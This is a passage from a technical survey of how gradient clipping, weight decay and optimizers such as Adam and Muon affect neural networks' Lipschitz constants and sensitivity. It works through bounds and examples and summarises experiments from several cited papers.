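The worst case is possible. For a single training example, a layer's gradient is a column vector times a row vector, so it has only one non-zero singular value and its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm. A series of examples that push the weights in the same direction therefore produces a total change with the largest spectral norm that clipping allows.

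Suppose a network has five layers that each start with a spectral norm of 1, and training takes 30,000 steps with η = 0.001 and c = 1. Under per-layer clipping, each layer's spectral norm can reach 1 + 30 = 31. The product bound is then 31⁵, or about 29 million. Doubling the number of steps raises it to 61⁵, or about 845 million.

Global clipping gives a lower figure because the layers share one threshold. At each step, the squared lengths of the five gradients add up to at most c². A single layer could still reach 31, but only if the other four stayed at 1, which would make the product 31. The product is largest when all five gradients have the same length, 1/√5, or about 0.45. Each layer then grows by 13.4, from 1 to 14.4, and the product bound is about 620,000.

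Real gradients change direction and partly cancel, so neither figure is a prediction. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and this one is nearly useless. For a classifier with a margin of 1.4, a Lipschitz bound of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.99, while a bound of 620,000 gives about 0.0000016.

Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that carries a fraction of each step into the next, loosens the bound further. With a fraction of 0.9, a steady run of gradients at the threshold builds up to steps ten times as long, so each layer can approach 301 instead of 31.

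### Turning the speed limit into a ceiling

Weight decay combined with clipping puts an upper limit on the weight matrix's norm, which clipping alone does not. The decay shrinks the matrix by a fraction λη at each step, so the norm after the step is at most (1 − λη)σ(W) + ηc. At a norm of c/λ, the decay removes ηc and the clipped gradient adds at most ηc, so a norm that starts below c/λ never exceeds it. The same argument gives Muon's limit of 1/λ, which doesn't include a clipping threshold because Muon's updates are already bounded.

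The ceiling limits sensitivity more tightly when the decay is stronger. With c = 1 and λ = 0.1, each layer's ceiling is 10, so the product bound for five layers cannot exceed 100,000. With λ = 0.01, the ceiling is 100, and the run in the example is too short to reach it. After 30,000 steps the bound on each layer is 26.7, not much below the 31 it would be without decay. With c = 1, a ceiling of 1 requires λ = 1, which is strong enough to halve the weights about every 700 steps if the gradients stop counteracting the decay.

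The ceiling also requires the decay to be applied outside the clipping. Some training code adds λW to the gradient and clips the sum. If the loss gradient is very large, clipping scales down the decay term along with it. The weights can then grow by almost ηc at that step with hardly any decay, so the ceiling no longer holds.

A shrinking step size can also stop the growth, because the growth is limited by the sum of the step sizes over the whole run. If η starts at 0.001 and falls by 0.1% at each step, the sum never exceeds 1. Each of the five layers then stays at or below 2, and the product bound is 32. But each layer's weights can then move at most a distance of 1 from where they started, so training fails if every good solution is further away.

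Sung, Kratsios and Forman (2025), in *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints*, prove a bound of this kind for networks with two layers and a single output. They do not clip. Instead, they divide a decaying schedule by an upper estimate of each weight matrix's gradient norm and use the result as the largest allowed step size. A matrix therefore moves at most 2C/N times the schedule's current value, where N is the number of training examples and C is a free constant. This has the same effect as clipping with a threshold that falls over time. With high probability over the random starting weights, the network satisfies

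Lipschitz constant ≤ K_act × (A + 2C × S / N)²

at every step. Here K_act is the activation's Lipschitz constant, A bounds the starting norms of the weight matrices and grows with the square root of the network's width, and S is roughly the sum of the schedule. The square is there because the network has two layers.

Sung and colleagues also prove that training still converges if C is large enough, but a larger C raises the bound. Their experiments are small regressions with a single input. The decaying schedule matched a constant step size in accuracy and gave smaller, less variable Lipschitz constants on two target functions, sin(x) and 1/x. But they also conclude that networks trained with a constant step size have similar regularity, so it is unclear how much the schedule helps in practice. They leave deeper networks to future work.

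### Why the bound fails for Adam

Adam rescales the gradient after clipping. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, then moves the weight by η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If clipping halves every gradient in a run, both the numerator and the denominator halve, and the updates stay the same.

This is clearest at the first step, when both of Adam's averages contain only one gradient, so Adam moves every weight by almost exactly η, up or down according to the gradient's sign. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and η = 0.001, this update can have a spectral norm of 1. With plain gradient descent and a clipping threshold of 1, the update's spectral norm could be at most 0.001. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would cut that limit by a factor of 100 but leave Adam's first step unchanged.

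With Adam's usual settings, which keep 90% of the first average and 99.9% of the second at each step, no weight can move by more than about 7.3η in one step. The resulting bound on a layer's growth depends on the number of entries in its matrix, not on the clipping threshold.

Clipping still changes how Adam responds to an unusually large gradient. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and one batch gives 100. Without clipping, Adam's running average of the gradient jumps to 10.9 and the square root of its running average of the squared gradient rises to 3.3, so the weight moves by 3.3η instead of η. The average of the squared gradient then takes thousands of steps to recover, and later updates are too small until it does. Clipping the gradient at 1 prevents both effects. Clipping Adam's final update instead of the gradient restores the growth bound.

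### Four ways to clip

Global and per-layer clipping cap gradients at a fixed length, while adaptive clipping limits the gradient's length relative to that of the weights it updates. Brock, De and colleagues introduced adaptive clipping in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) after finding that ordinary clipping kept their image networks stable only with a carefully tuned threshold, which they had to retune for each depth, batch size and step size. They reasoned that training becomes unstable when a step changes a weight matrix by a large fraction of its size. In plain gradient descent, this fraction is the step size η times the ratio of the gradient's length to the weights' length.

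Adaptive clipping works on each row of a weight matrix separately. If the row's gradient is longer than a times the length of the row's weights, the rule scales the gradient down to that limit. With a = 0.01, the weights (3, 4) have length 5 and allow a gradient of length 0.05, so a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.03, 0.04). The rule treats rows of weights shorter than 0.001 as having that length, because otherwise a row that starts at zero could never change. Adaptive clipping sets only a maximum, whereas the earlier method LARS makes the size of every update a fixed proportion of the size of the weights, whatever the gradient.

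Adaptive clipping gives a weaker long-run guarantee than a fixed threshold because the allowed step grows in proportion to the weights. With learning rate η and clipping factor a, a matrix's length can rise by a factor of 1 + ηa per step, which compounds. One setting that Brock and colleagues tested, η = 1.6 and a = 0.01, allows growth of 1.6% per step even without momentum, enough to double the weights in 44 steps if every gradient pushed outwards. If the weight decay λ is at least a, the matrix's length cannot grow (apart from very short rows), but if λ is smaller, the length has no ceiling. Brock and colleagues also found that it was always better not to clip the final layer, so that layer's growth has no bound.

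Spectral clipping caps the singular values of a layer's gradient matrix at a threshold τ. Yukhimchuk and colleagues chose this rule after feeding improbable words to GPT-2, a small language model. A few such words in a batch raised the largest singular values of the gradients but hardly affected the rest.

Suppose a gradient matrix has 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Spectral clipping at 1 gives 1 and 0.5. Per-layer clipping at 1 divides the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm, 3.04, and gives 0.99 and 0.16. Both rules limit the growth of the layer's spectral norm to η per step. Spectral clipping keeps the smaller component intact but changes the gradient's direction, since the two components no longer have their original proportions.

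| Type of clipping | What it bounds | Largest growth of a layer's spectral norm per step | Effect on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Length of the whole gradient, at c | ηc, shared among the layers | None |
| Per-layer | Length of each layer's gradient, at c | ηc | Changes the balance between layers |
| Adaptive | Length of each row's gradient relative to its weights, at a | ηa × length of the weight matrix | Changes the balance between rows and between layers |
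| Spectral | Largest singular value of each layer's gradient, at τ | ητ | Changes the balance within and between layers |

The growth rates in the table assume plain gradient descent and fixed thresholds. Yukhimchuk and colleagues also propose thresholds that follow recent gradients, but an engineer cannot calculate a growth rate for these before training. One version averages the largest singular value over time, with a weight of 0.1 on the current step. If that value has been 1 and jumps to 100, the threshold rises to 10.9, so the step can be almost eleven times as large as usual. The other version uses a quantile of earlier values only, so a spike cannot raise its own threshold.

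### Layer limits bound the parameter gradient

Lipschitz limits on the layers, together with bounded inputs, imply a bound on the parameter gradient, but the converse does not hold.

For one training example, the gradient of the weight matrix W_k is the product of two vectors. One is the input x_k that reaches layer k, and the other is the derivative d_k of the loss with respect to W_k x_k. The gradient's length is ‖d_k‖ × ‖x_k‖. On the way back from the output to layer k, each later layer multiplies the length of this derivative by at most its own Lipschitz constant. In a network without biases, whose activations have constant 1 and map zero to zero, the earlier layers can in the same way stretch the original input by at most the product of their constants. Therefore

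length of the gradient of W_k ≤ L × X × (product of the constants of all the other layers)

where X is the largest input length and L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the output. For cross-entropy, L is √2.

If five layers each have a Lipschitz limit of 1 and inputs have length at most 1, each layer's gradient has length at most 1.41 and the whole gradient at most 3.2. Per-layer clipping at 1.5 would never change this network's gradients. If each layer's limit is 2, these bounds rise to 22.6 and about 51.

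Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, derive a bound of this form, and Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, derive one that also covers biases. Both papers use their bounds for differentially private training, where clipping each example's gradient separately is slow, uses a lot of memory and distorts the average gradient. With layer limits, the network's structure bounds the gradient, so clipping is unnecessary.

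Béthune and colleagues bound each layer's gradient with a procedure that resembles backpropagation but uses single numbers in place of vectors. A forward pass computes how large each layer's input can be. A backward pass starts from the loss's Lipschitz constant and multiplies by each layer's constant in turn to find how large each layer's gradient can be. After each update, a projection brings the weights back within their limits. Barczewski and Ramon compute the bound from the current weight norms, which may be well below their limits, so their bound can tighten during training.

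Private training adds noise in proportion to the sensitivity bound, so a loose bound adds more noise than necessary. Béthune and colleagues analyse a network whose D layers all have the same Lipschitz constant K. If K is above 1, the bound grows like K^D, so in a deep network the noise overwhelms the gradient. If K is below 1, the gradients vanish. If K is 1 and the layers have no biases, the bound grows only like √D. The researchers therefore favour orthogonal layers, which keep the actual gradients close to the bound.

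### A small parameter gradient does not limit sensitivity

One paper on a fault-detection network nonetheless claims that clipping bounds the input Jacobian. The one-weight model is a counterexample, since it ends with a zero parameter gradient and a sensitivity of 100. High sensitivity is correct there because the model fits the rule y = 100x, but a model can also end with a zero parameter gradient and high sensitivity when the task doesn't require it.

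Consider a classifier with the score wx and two labels, where x = 1 always has the first label and x = −1 the second. Any positive w classifies both correctly. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), and its gradient with respect to w has magnitude 1/(1 + e^w). This is 0.5 at w = 0 and falls as w grows, so clipping at a threshold of 1 never changes the gradient. The gradient also never reaches zero, so training keeps raising w. With a step size of 1, w passes 10 after about 22,000 steps. The score's sensitivity to x is then 10, while the gradient with respect to w is about 0.00005.

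A bound in this direction does exist, but it uses the gradient of the output, not the gradient of the loss that clipping acts on. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* proves that, for a network with a single output,

‖gradient of f with respect to x‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖gradient of f with respect to W₁‖

where f is the output, W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and ‖W₁‖ is its spectral norm.

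The paper combines this inequality with a stability condition. At a solution that fits every training example exactly, small errors in the weights must not grow from one step to the next, or training will leave the solution. In the one-weight model, each step multiplies the error in w by 1 − ηx², so stability requires x² ≤ 2/η. Since x is the derivative of the output with respect to w, a larger step size η rules out solutions where the output depends strongly on the weights. In a general network, stability requires the squared derivative of the output with respect to any single weight, averaged over the training examples, to be at most 2/η.

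The resulting limit on sensitivity is loose. With a million weights and η = 0.1, the output gradient can be as large as about 4,500, and the inequality multiplies this by ‖W₁‖/‖x‖. Stronger stability conditions reduce the dependence on the number of weights, but they use a norm of the gradient that is closer to its largest entry. The limit is also useful only if the first layer's norm stays moderate. In a small network trained to classify pictures of clothing, this norm rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps and had nearly levelled off by the end. In the one-weight model, ‖W₁‖ is the sensitivity itself, so the inequality does not limit it.

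Clipping can even weaken this indirect control. For example, the one-weight model with x = 1 and η = 2.5 breaks the stability condition. Without clipping, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, and training diverges. Clipping at a threshold of 1 limits each step to a length of 2.5, so the error ends up in a cycle, for example between 1.2 and −1.3, and training stays near a solution that it would otherwise have left.

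### What clipping does to convergence

Most of the theory of clipping concerns whether and how fast training reaches a point where the parameter gradient is close to zero. A central concept is the smoothness of the loss, which is how quickly the parameter gradient changes as the weights change. This is also a Lipschitz constant, but it is separate from the network's sensitivity to its input.

Classical theory assumes one smoothness constant for all weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, measured smoothness while training a recurrent language model and found that the loss curved more where the gradient was larger. They replaced the single constant with the condition

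curvature ≤ L₀ + L₁ × ‖gradient‖

where curvature is the spectral norm of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. They suspect that the correlation arises because the gradient and the curvature share factors. In a network without activations, both contain products of the layers' weight matrices. Large weights can therefore make the loss steep and sharply curved at once, and clipping shortens the resulting steps without removing the cause.

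The function x⁴ satisfies their condition but has no single smoothness constant. Starting from x = 10, gradient descent with a fixed step size diverges unless the step size is below 0.005. Even with a step size close to that limit, it takes about 2,500 steps to reach 0.1, because the gradient near zero is very small. Clipping the gradient at a threshold of 1 makes a step size of 0.1 safe. Clipped descent moves 0.1 per step until x is about 0.6, then continues unclipped, and reaches 0.1 after about 210 steps in total.

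Zhang and colleagues prove that clipped gradient descent can be faster than fixed-step descent by an arbitrarily large factor. The number of steps needed to bring the gradient's norm below ε grows like L₀/ε² with clipping and at least like L₁M/(ε² log M) with a fixed step, where M is the largest gradient norm among weights whose loss is no higher than at the start. Clipping helps most from a bad starting point, which makes M large.

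*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) analyses clipping for any threshold c. Without noise, clipping only shortens the steps, so training still converges to a point of zero gradient. With learning rate η, reaching a solution at distance R takes at least R/(ηc) steps, so T steps are enough only if ηcT is at least R. However, the growth bound on each layer's norm is useful only if ηcT is small.

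When gradients are noisy, clipping also shifts the point where training settles. Suppose the model is a single number w, trained on ten examples with loss ½(w − target)². Nine targets are 0 and one is 10, so the average loss is lowest at w = 1. If training uses one example at a time and clips gradients at 1, the tenth example's gradient never exceeds 1 in size, and the gradients balance where 9w = 1, at w ≈ 0.11. A smaller step size does not remove this error. A higher threshold reduces it, and in this example a threshold of 9 or more removes it.

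If w is the weight in f(x) = wx and every input is 1, clipping has lowered the sensitivity from 1 to 0.11. With nine targets of 10 and one of 0, however, the average loss is lowest at w = 9, and clipping raises w, and so the sensitivity, to 9.89. Clipping biases w towards the majority of examples, which can raise sensitivity as easily as lower it.

Koloskova and colleagues prove that the gradient norm where clipped training settles is at most min(σ, σ²/c), up to a constant factor, where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and c is the clipping threshold. They also construct losses on which clipped training does no better than this bound, so their assumptions allow no stronger guarantee.

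*Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (Lobanov and Koloskova, 2026) gives conditions that avoid this error for models large enough to fit every training example. It assumes that the average squared length of the individual examples' gradients is at most ρ times the squared length of the full gradient. Every example's gradient is then zero wherever the full gradient is zero, so clipping changes nothing there. The ten conflicting targets violate this assumption. When it holds and each batch has at least 72(ρ − 1) examples, clipped training converges about as fast as it would without noise. Clipping then does not change the set of possible final solutions, so it can affect sensitivity only by changing which of them training reaches.

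For heavy-tailed noise, where extreme gradients are so common that the variance may be infinite, Yukhimchuk and colleagues prove a convergence rate for spectral clipping that matches the best possible rate for ordinary clipping. When the variance is finite, one of their bounds is lowest without clipping.

*Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) covers a method that clips each example's gradient before averaging the batch. Nobile and Grohs prove that the method converges at the best possible rate on average, and also with high probability in a single run, up to logarithmic factors. The threshold for the k-th example in a batch grows with k, in proportion to √k when the variance is finite. In that case, the averaged gradient for a batch of 64 can be up to 5.4 times as long as the first example's threshold, and the bound on each layer's growth is looser by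 the same factor.

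## How sensitivity changes in training without these limits

Clipping limits how fast a layer's norm can grow, but that limit is far too high to predict the growth in an ordinary run. Engineers can find out how much sensitivity grows only by measuring it, and they need that baseline to judge whether a control has lowered sensitivity.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is infeasible, so researchers estimate it from above and below. The product bound gives the upper estimate. For the lower estimate, they compute the input Jacobian at each training example and take the largest spectral norm, since the true constant can't be smaller than the network's sensitivity at any single input.

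### The gap between the two estimates

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked the lower estimate and the product bound while training networks with no Lipschitz control. Their simplest network has one hidden layer of 256 units and sorts signals of 40 numbers into ten classes. Under plain gradient descent, its lower estimate grew 63-fold and its product bound 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower estimate grew 40-fold and the product bound 10-fold.

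The gap is much larger in deep networks. Khromov and Singh also trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier with residual connections, on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs. The network's product bound was about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the two estimates reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

Khromov and Singh tested which estimate is closer to the true value by training a small classifier on 45 points in a plane, where they could check the sensitivity almost everywhere. The lower estimate was 135.8 and the product bound was 389.1. The highest sensitivity at any of a million points spread over the region was 144.2, 6% above the lower estimate. Sensitivity peaked near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lie close to those boundaries.

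Nobody can cover the space of photographs in this way, so for an 18-layer ImageNet classifier, Khromov and Singh averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the highest sensitivity. Sensitivity was higher at these blends than at ordinary images, but less than twice as high. This makes the lower estimate a good guide to behaviour near the data. It can't support a certified radius, because an untested input may be far more sensitive.

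Late in training, both estimates grew roughly as a power of the training time. The table shows the growth implied by the fitted powers each time the training time doubles. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network, data and loss | Lower estimate | Product bound |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 40-number signals, cross-entropy | +38% | +51% |
| One hidden layer, 40-number signals, squared error | +54% | +74% |
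| Five-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | +22% | +16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, cross-entropy | +40% | 160-fold |

For ResNet-50, the fit covers only epochs 60 to 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Over those epochs, the lower estimate rose by about 22% and the product bound rose about 19-fold. The product bound can therefore be misleading about the trend in sensitivity as well as its level.

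Part of the growth in the Lipschitz constant comes from the scale of the scores, which cross-entropy keeps pushing up even after every answer is correct. Khromov and Singh found much lower sensitivity when they measured the probabilities instead of the scores. The margins grow along with the scores, so a rising Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself mean that a classifier's answers have become easier to change. Scale doesn't explain all of the growth, because the constant also rose with squared error, which fixes the target outputs.

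Sensitivity also depends on the optimizer. Khromov and Singh trained the same small network with Adam and with plain gradient descent, stopping both runs at the same small parameter gradient, and the network became much more sensitive under Adam. Adam took about 1,100 epochs to reach that gradient, and gradient descent took 83,000. They suggest that the total distance the weights travel explains the difference in sensitivity, since it followed a similar trend to the Lipschitz estimates. If so, clipping would do little to limit sensitivity under Adam, because lowering the threshold hardly shortens Adam's typical steps.

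### Three forces on each layer's norm

In *Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks*, Luo, McDermott and colleagues (2025) explain why the product bound grows. They can study one layer at a time because the logarithm of the product bound is the sum of the logarithms of the layers' spectral norms.

A weight matrix W with spectral norm σ stretches one input direction, v, more than any other, and maps it to an output direction, u, where u and v are unit vectors. If a training step adds a small matrix D to W, the spectral norm changes by about u · (Dv). For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, u and v both point along the first axis, so only the top-left entry of D affects this estimate. If that entry is 0.1, the norm rises from 3 to 3.1, and if it is −0.1, the norm falls to 2.9.

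Three forces then act on the norm in each step of gradient descent. Their sizes, as fractions of the current norm, are:

- **The gradient's push:** −η × u · (Gv) / σ, where η is the step size and G is the layer's parameter gradient over the whole dataset. The norm rises if the loss falls when W stretches v further.
- **Mini-batch noise:** a random change with an average of zero and a standard deviation of η × s / σ, where s is the standard deviation of u · (Gv) from batch to batch.
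- **Curvature drift:** η² × C / (2σ), which is never negative. C takes every pair of weights in the layer, multiplies the covariance of their gradient noise by the second derivative of the spectral norm with respect to both weights, and adds up the results.

The drift arises because noise in directions other than the top one raises the norm whichever way it points, so noise that averages out to zero still raises the norm on average. In the same example, changing the top-right entry from 0 to either 0.1 or −0.1 raises the norm from 3 to 3.0019.

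Curvature drift is stronger when the top two singular values are close. If the second singular value is 2.9 instead of 1, the same change of 0.1 raises the norm from 3 to 3.021, an increase about eleven times as large. The drift could therefore be stronger in a layer with a capped norm, because exact projection leaves several singular values tied at the limit. The formula doesn't cover ties, since Luo and colleagues assume that all the singular values differ.

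For the whole network, the pushes and drifts of all the layers add up in the exponent:

expected product bound = starting bound × e^(total push) × e^(total drift)

The starting bound depends on the distribution of the initial weights. A large matrix with m rows and n columns of independent random entries with standard deviation s has a spectral norm of about (√m + √n) × s. Under Kaiming initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, s is √(2/n), so a square layer of any width starts with a spectral norm of about 2.83. Ten such layers have a product bound of about 33,000 before the first training step.

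### Testing the formulas on small networks

Luo and colleagues tested the formulas on a network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They trained it for 200 epochs (about 39,000 steps) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, using gradient descent without momentum, a step size of 0.001 and batches of 256. The predicted product bound closely followed the measured one on both datasets. It also did so when they added standard techniques such as dropout, weight decay, batch normalisation and training on adversarial examples. The bound mostly rose, though not at every step.

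These tests check that the three forces account for the growth, but they don't predict it. The formulas use gradients recorded during each run, so they can't give the final bound before training starts. Recording the gradients also takes a lot of computation. Even though Luo and colleagues estimated each layer's noise from the examples in the current batch, the experiments took more than 570 hours on one graphics processor.

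In another run, the CIFAR-10 network trained for about 153,000 steps, or 786 epochs, and its product bound was still rising at the end. Most of the increase came from the gradient's push, which raised the logarithm of the bound by roughly 3.5, multiplying the bound by about 33. Curvature drift added roughly 0.16 to the logarithm, a further 17% increase in the bound. The layers grew at different rates, and no layer's norm rose by more than about a factor of three, but moderate increases in several layers multiplied into a large increase in the bound. Most of the noise's effect came from correlations between weights in the same layer, so a model that treats each weight's noise as independent would miss most of it.

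Luo and colleagues conclude that the expected bound grows without limit, because the drift stays positive when the gradient's push fades. Their argument doesn't establish this, because a total can stay finite even if every step adds to it, as with the shrinking step sizes in the previous section. Near a perfect fit, each example's gradient tends to zero, so the noise and the drift also shrink. The long training run shows that growth can continue for hundreds of epochs, but not that it never stops.

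Batch size mainly affected how much the bound varied. Luo and colleagues trained with batches of 32 to 384 examples and found that the bound's variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to batch size, as predicted. With batches of 256, five different random orders of the examples gave nearly the same curve. In their formula, curvature drift also falls in inverse proportion to batch size, so larger batches should slow the average growth a little.

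The theory assumes plain gradient descent, with no momentum or Adam, and no residual connections, so it doesn't match most modern training runs. It also treats the gradient noise as normally distributed, which is doubtful for small batches, and as independent from layer to layer. Because the same batch produces every layer's gradient, an unusual example can disturb all the layers at once, and the bound would then vary more than the formulas predict. The theory describes only the product bound, which can rise much faster than sensitivity on real data.

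Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), includes this work as a chapter and extends it in two others. One derives general formulas for the derivatives of singular values, which the curvature term depends on. The other relates the Lipschitz constant to the frequencies in the training data and finds that high-frequency signals, such as fine detail in an image, produce larger gradients than low-frequency ones.

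### Scaling gradients down is different from clipping them

One experiment by Luo and colleagues comes close to testing gradient clipping. They trained a network with three fully connected layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and multiplied every parameter gradient by √ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. In some runs they also added random noise with a weight of √(1 − ρ). As ρ decreased over the range they tested, the final product bound fell from roughly 6.5 to roughly 4.5, with or without the noise.

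Their formula predicts this. Scaling the gradient by √ρ multiplies the total push by √ρ and the total drift by ρ, so both exponents shrink. But the calculation assumes that the gradients before scaling are the same in both runs. The run with smaller steps takes longer to reach a good fit, so its later gradients are larger than the original run's.

In plain gradient descent without added noise, multiplying every gradient by √ρ is the same as multiplying the step size by √ρ. With ρ = 0.25, the network trains at half the step size for the same number of steps, so its bound may be lower only because it has trained less. In the one-weight model, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, sensitivity reaches 65 after ten steps, or 40 if every gradient is halved. With enough steps, both versions approach 100. A fair test would compare networks at the same training loss, but Luo and colleagues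 do not report one.

Clipping shrinks only the gradients above the threshold, and shrinks the longest ones most. This changes the balance between batches and can shift where training settles, while scaling every gradient equally does not. The added noise resembles clipping even less than equal scaling does, because clipping limits extreme gradients.

The three-force formula suggests how clipping could slow the growth of the product bound. Suppose one gradient in 100 is ten times as long as the rest, and every gradient raises the norms in proportion to its length. Clipping the long ones to the usual length would cut the total push by about 8%. If the total push was 3.5, the bound would grow about 25-fold instead of 33-fold. This is only an illustration, because it ignores how the clipped steps would change the rest of the run. Khromov and Singh also derive a growth bound that assumes limited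 gradients and mention clipping as one way to meet that assumption, but they don't train with clipping.

### Wrong labels can raise or lower sensitivity

Luo and colleagues also replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, and the final product bound fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. They explain this by assuming that the gradients from random labels point in all directions and cancel on average, which leaves a weaker overall gradient to increase the norms.

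In contrast, Khromov and Singh found that when they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 100% of the labels shuffled, their lower estimate of sensitivity first rose with the share of shuffled labels and then fell. A network that memorises wrong labels has to change its answer sharply between similar images, which makes it more sensitive. Beyond a certain level of noise, it can no longer memorise them all and moves towards giving the same answer for every image, which makes it less sensitive. Wider networks could memorise more wrong labels before this happened.

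The two studies differ in data, network and measure, so they don't directly contradict each other. Khromov and Singh trained for up to 20,000 epochs, which gives a network time to memorise. Once it does, the random labels no longer cancel out, and the assumption behind the steady fall no longer holds.

### Sensitivity peaks at a medium width

A network's size also affects its sensitivity in a way that the product of layer norms alone wouldn't suggest. As a network gets wider, its test error often falls, rises to a peak when the network is just large enough to fit all its training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

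Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found that sensitivity follows the same pattern. They measured the root mean square of the input Jacobian's norm over the training examples, which can be well below the largest norm. Both this measure and the product bound peaked at about the width where the networks could just fit the data.

Khromov and Singh found the same peak in their lower estimate. In one set of CIFAR-10 networks, the estimate was 148 at a width of 5, 756 at a width of 10 and 106 at a width of 40. The widest of these networks had the most weights and the lowest sensitivity.

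Gamba and colleagues also tracked their measure during training on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels corrupted. In networks too small to fit the data, sensitivity soon levelled off. In networks near the critical width, it rose for as long as the training error was falling, and they ended up the most sensitive. Much wider networks fitted the data quickly, and their sensitivity then rose only slowly. The weights of most layers also moved furthest, relative to their starting values, in networks near the critical width, which again links sensitivity to the distance the weights travel. Because sensitivity changes differently at different widths, a baseline from a small network may not carry over to a large one.

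The theory extends the previous section's inequality from single inputs to an average over the training data. The averaged inequality supports clipping no more than the single-input one does.

### Evidence from transformers

Khromov and Singh tracked only the lower estimate for a 12-layer vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and treats them as tokens, because a standard transformer has no finite product bound. They trained the model once on ImageNet and computed the estimate on 50,000 of the images. They report that the growth they saw in smaller networks also occurs in larger models. Gamba and colleagues found the same peak at a medium width in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, and similar behaviour in translation models.

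The evidence from language models is less direct. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) followed GPT-2 through training and found no systematic drift in two normalised measures of how well the model keeps different prompts apart. One was a co-Lipschitz constant, roughly the smallest factor by which the model stretches the distance between two prompts. The Lipschitz constant is the largest such factor, so it can grow while the smallest stays fixed. For example, changing the entries of a diagonal matrix from 3 and 1 to 30 and 1 leaves its smallest stretch at 1 but raises its largest from 3 to 30.

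*MSign* (2026) examines how the singular values of a language model's weight matrices change during training. Its main measure is the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is high when a matrix stretches many directions about equally and close to 1 when one direction dominates. *MSign* reports that stable ranks collapse as training progresses. For example, a matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10 has a spectral norm of 1 at a stable rank of 100 and a spectral norm of 2 at a stable rank of 25. An engineer who monitors only the overall size of the weights would miss this increase in the layer's largest stretch, because the Frobenius norm stays the same.

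For a linear layer, the Lipschitz constant rises by exactly the same factor. For blocks that also contain activations, *MSign* derives an upper bound, and a rise in that bound doesn't prove that sensitivity on real text has risen. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) shows how much the gap between looser and tighter estimates can depend on the training method. When training on CIFAR-10 penalised a simple upper estimate of the Lipschitz constant, that estimate came very close to a tighter one, but accuracy fell.

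## Experiments that limit layers' Lipschitz constants

A low Lipschitz constant isn't enough to judge a network by, since a network that gives every input the same output has a constant of 0. An experiment that limits layers' Lipschitz constants therefore has to compare networks at the same accuracy or record how accuracy changes as the limit tightens.

Newhouse and colleagues trained about 2,400 small networks and recorded the lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) at each level of the Lipschitz bound. About 1,600 were CIFAR-10 classifiers with three weight matrices and 256 units in each hidden layer. The other 800 were transformers with about 2 million parameters that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's text. Each run used one combination of optimizer, method of limiting the layers, limit strength and step size.

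### Muon and AdamW

Networks trained with Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. This held in both tasks, with both weight decay and spectral normalisation. With AdamW, only the spectral hammer gave a competitive combination of loss and bound, but it doesn't guarantee that its limit holds.

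Newhouse and colleagues suspect that Muon does better because each of its updates has a known maximum spectral norm, so the limiting method has to correct only a small overshoot after each step. They did not test this explanation separately.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The classifier runs covered 928 settings with Muon and 682 with AdamW, over different ranges of limits and step sizes. Taking the best loss at each level of the bound favours the optimizer with more settings. All the classifier runs also used the same random seed. These limitations are unlikely to explain the gap, since it appears in two tasks and with two limiting methods.

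Among the Muon classifiers, spectral normalisation and the two spectral caps came within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay, with a smaller Lipschitz bound. The other methods came within 4%. However, the best classifiers used loose limits of 5 or 6 per layer, so the product over the three layers could reach 125 or 216.

These figures use the root mean square of a vector's entries as its size, which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries and the classifier's output has ten, so multiplying a bound by √(10/3,072), or about 0.057, gives the Euclidean bound. For example, 216 becomes about 12.

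### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers that each labelled about 45% of unaltered test images correctly. One, trained with Muon and a soft cap of 3 per layer, had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8, about 500 times as high. In the Euclidean norm, the bounds are 0.87 and 435.

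The attack searched for small changes to 2,000 test images that would make each network misclassify them, with a gradually rising cap on the length of the change. The limited network's accuracy fell more smoothly and stayed higher under the larger changes. On unaltered images, it gave the correct label a lower average probability than the other network did, but that probability declined slowly as the changes grew, while the other network's dropped sharply.

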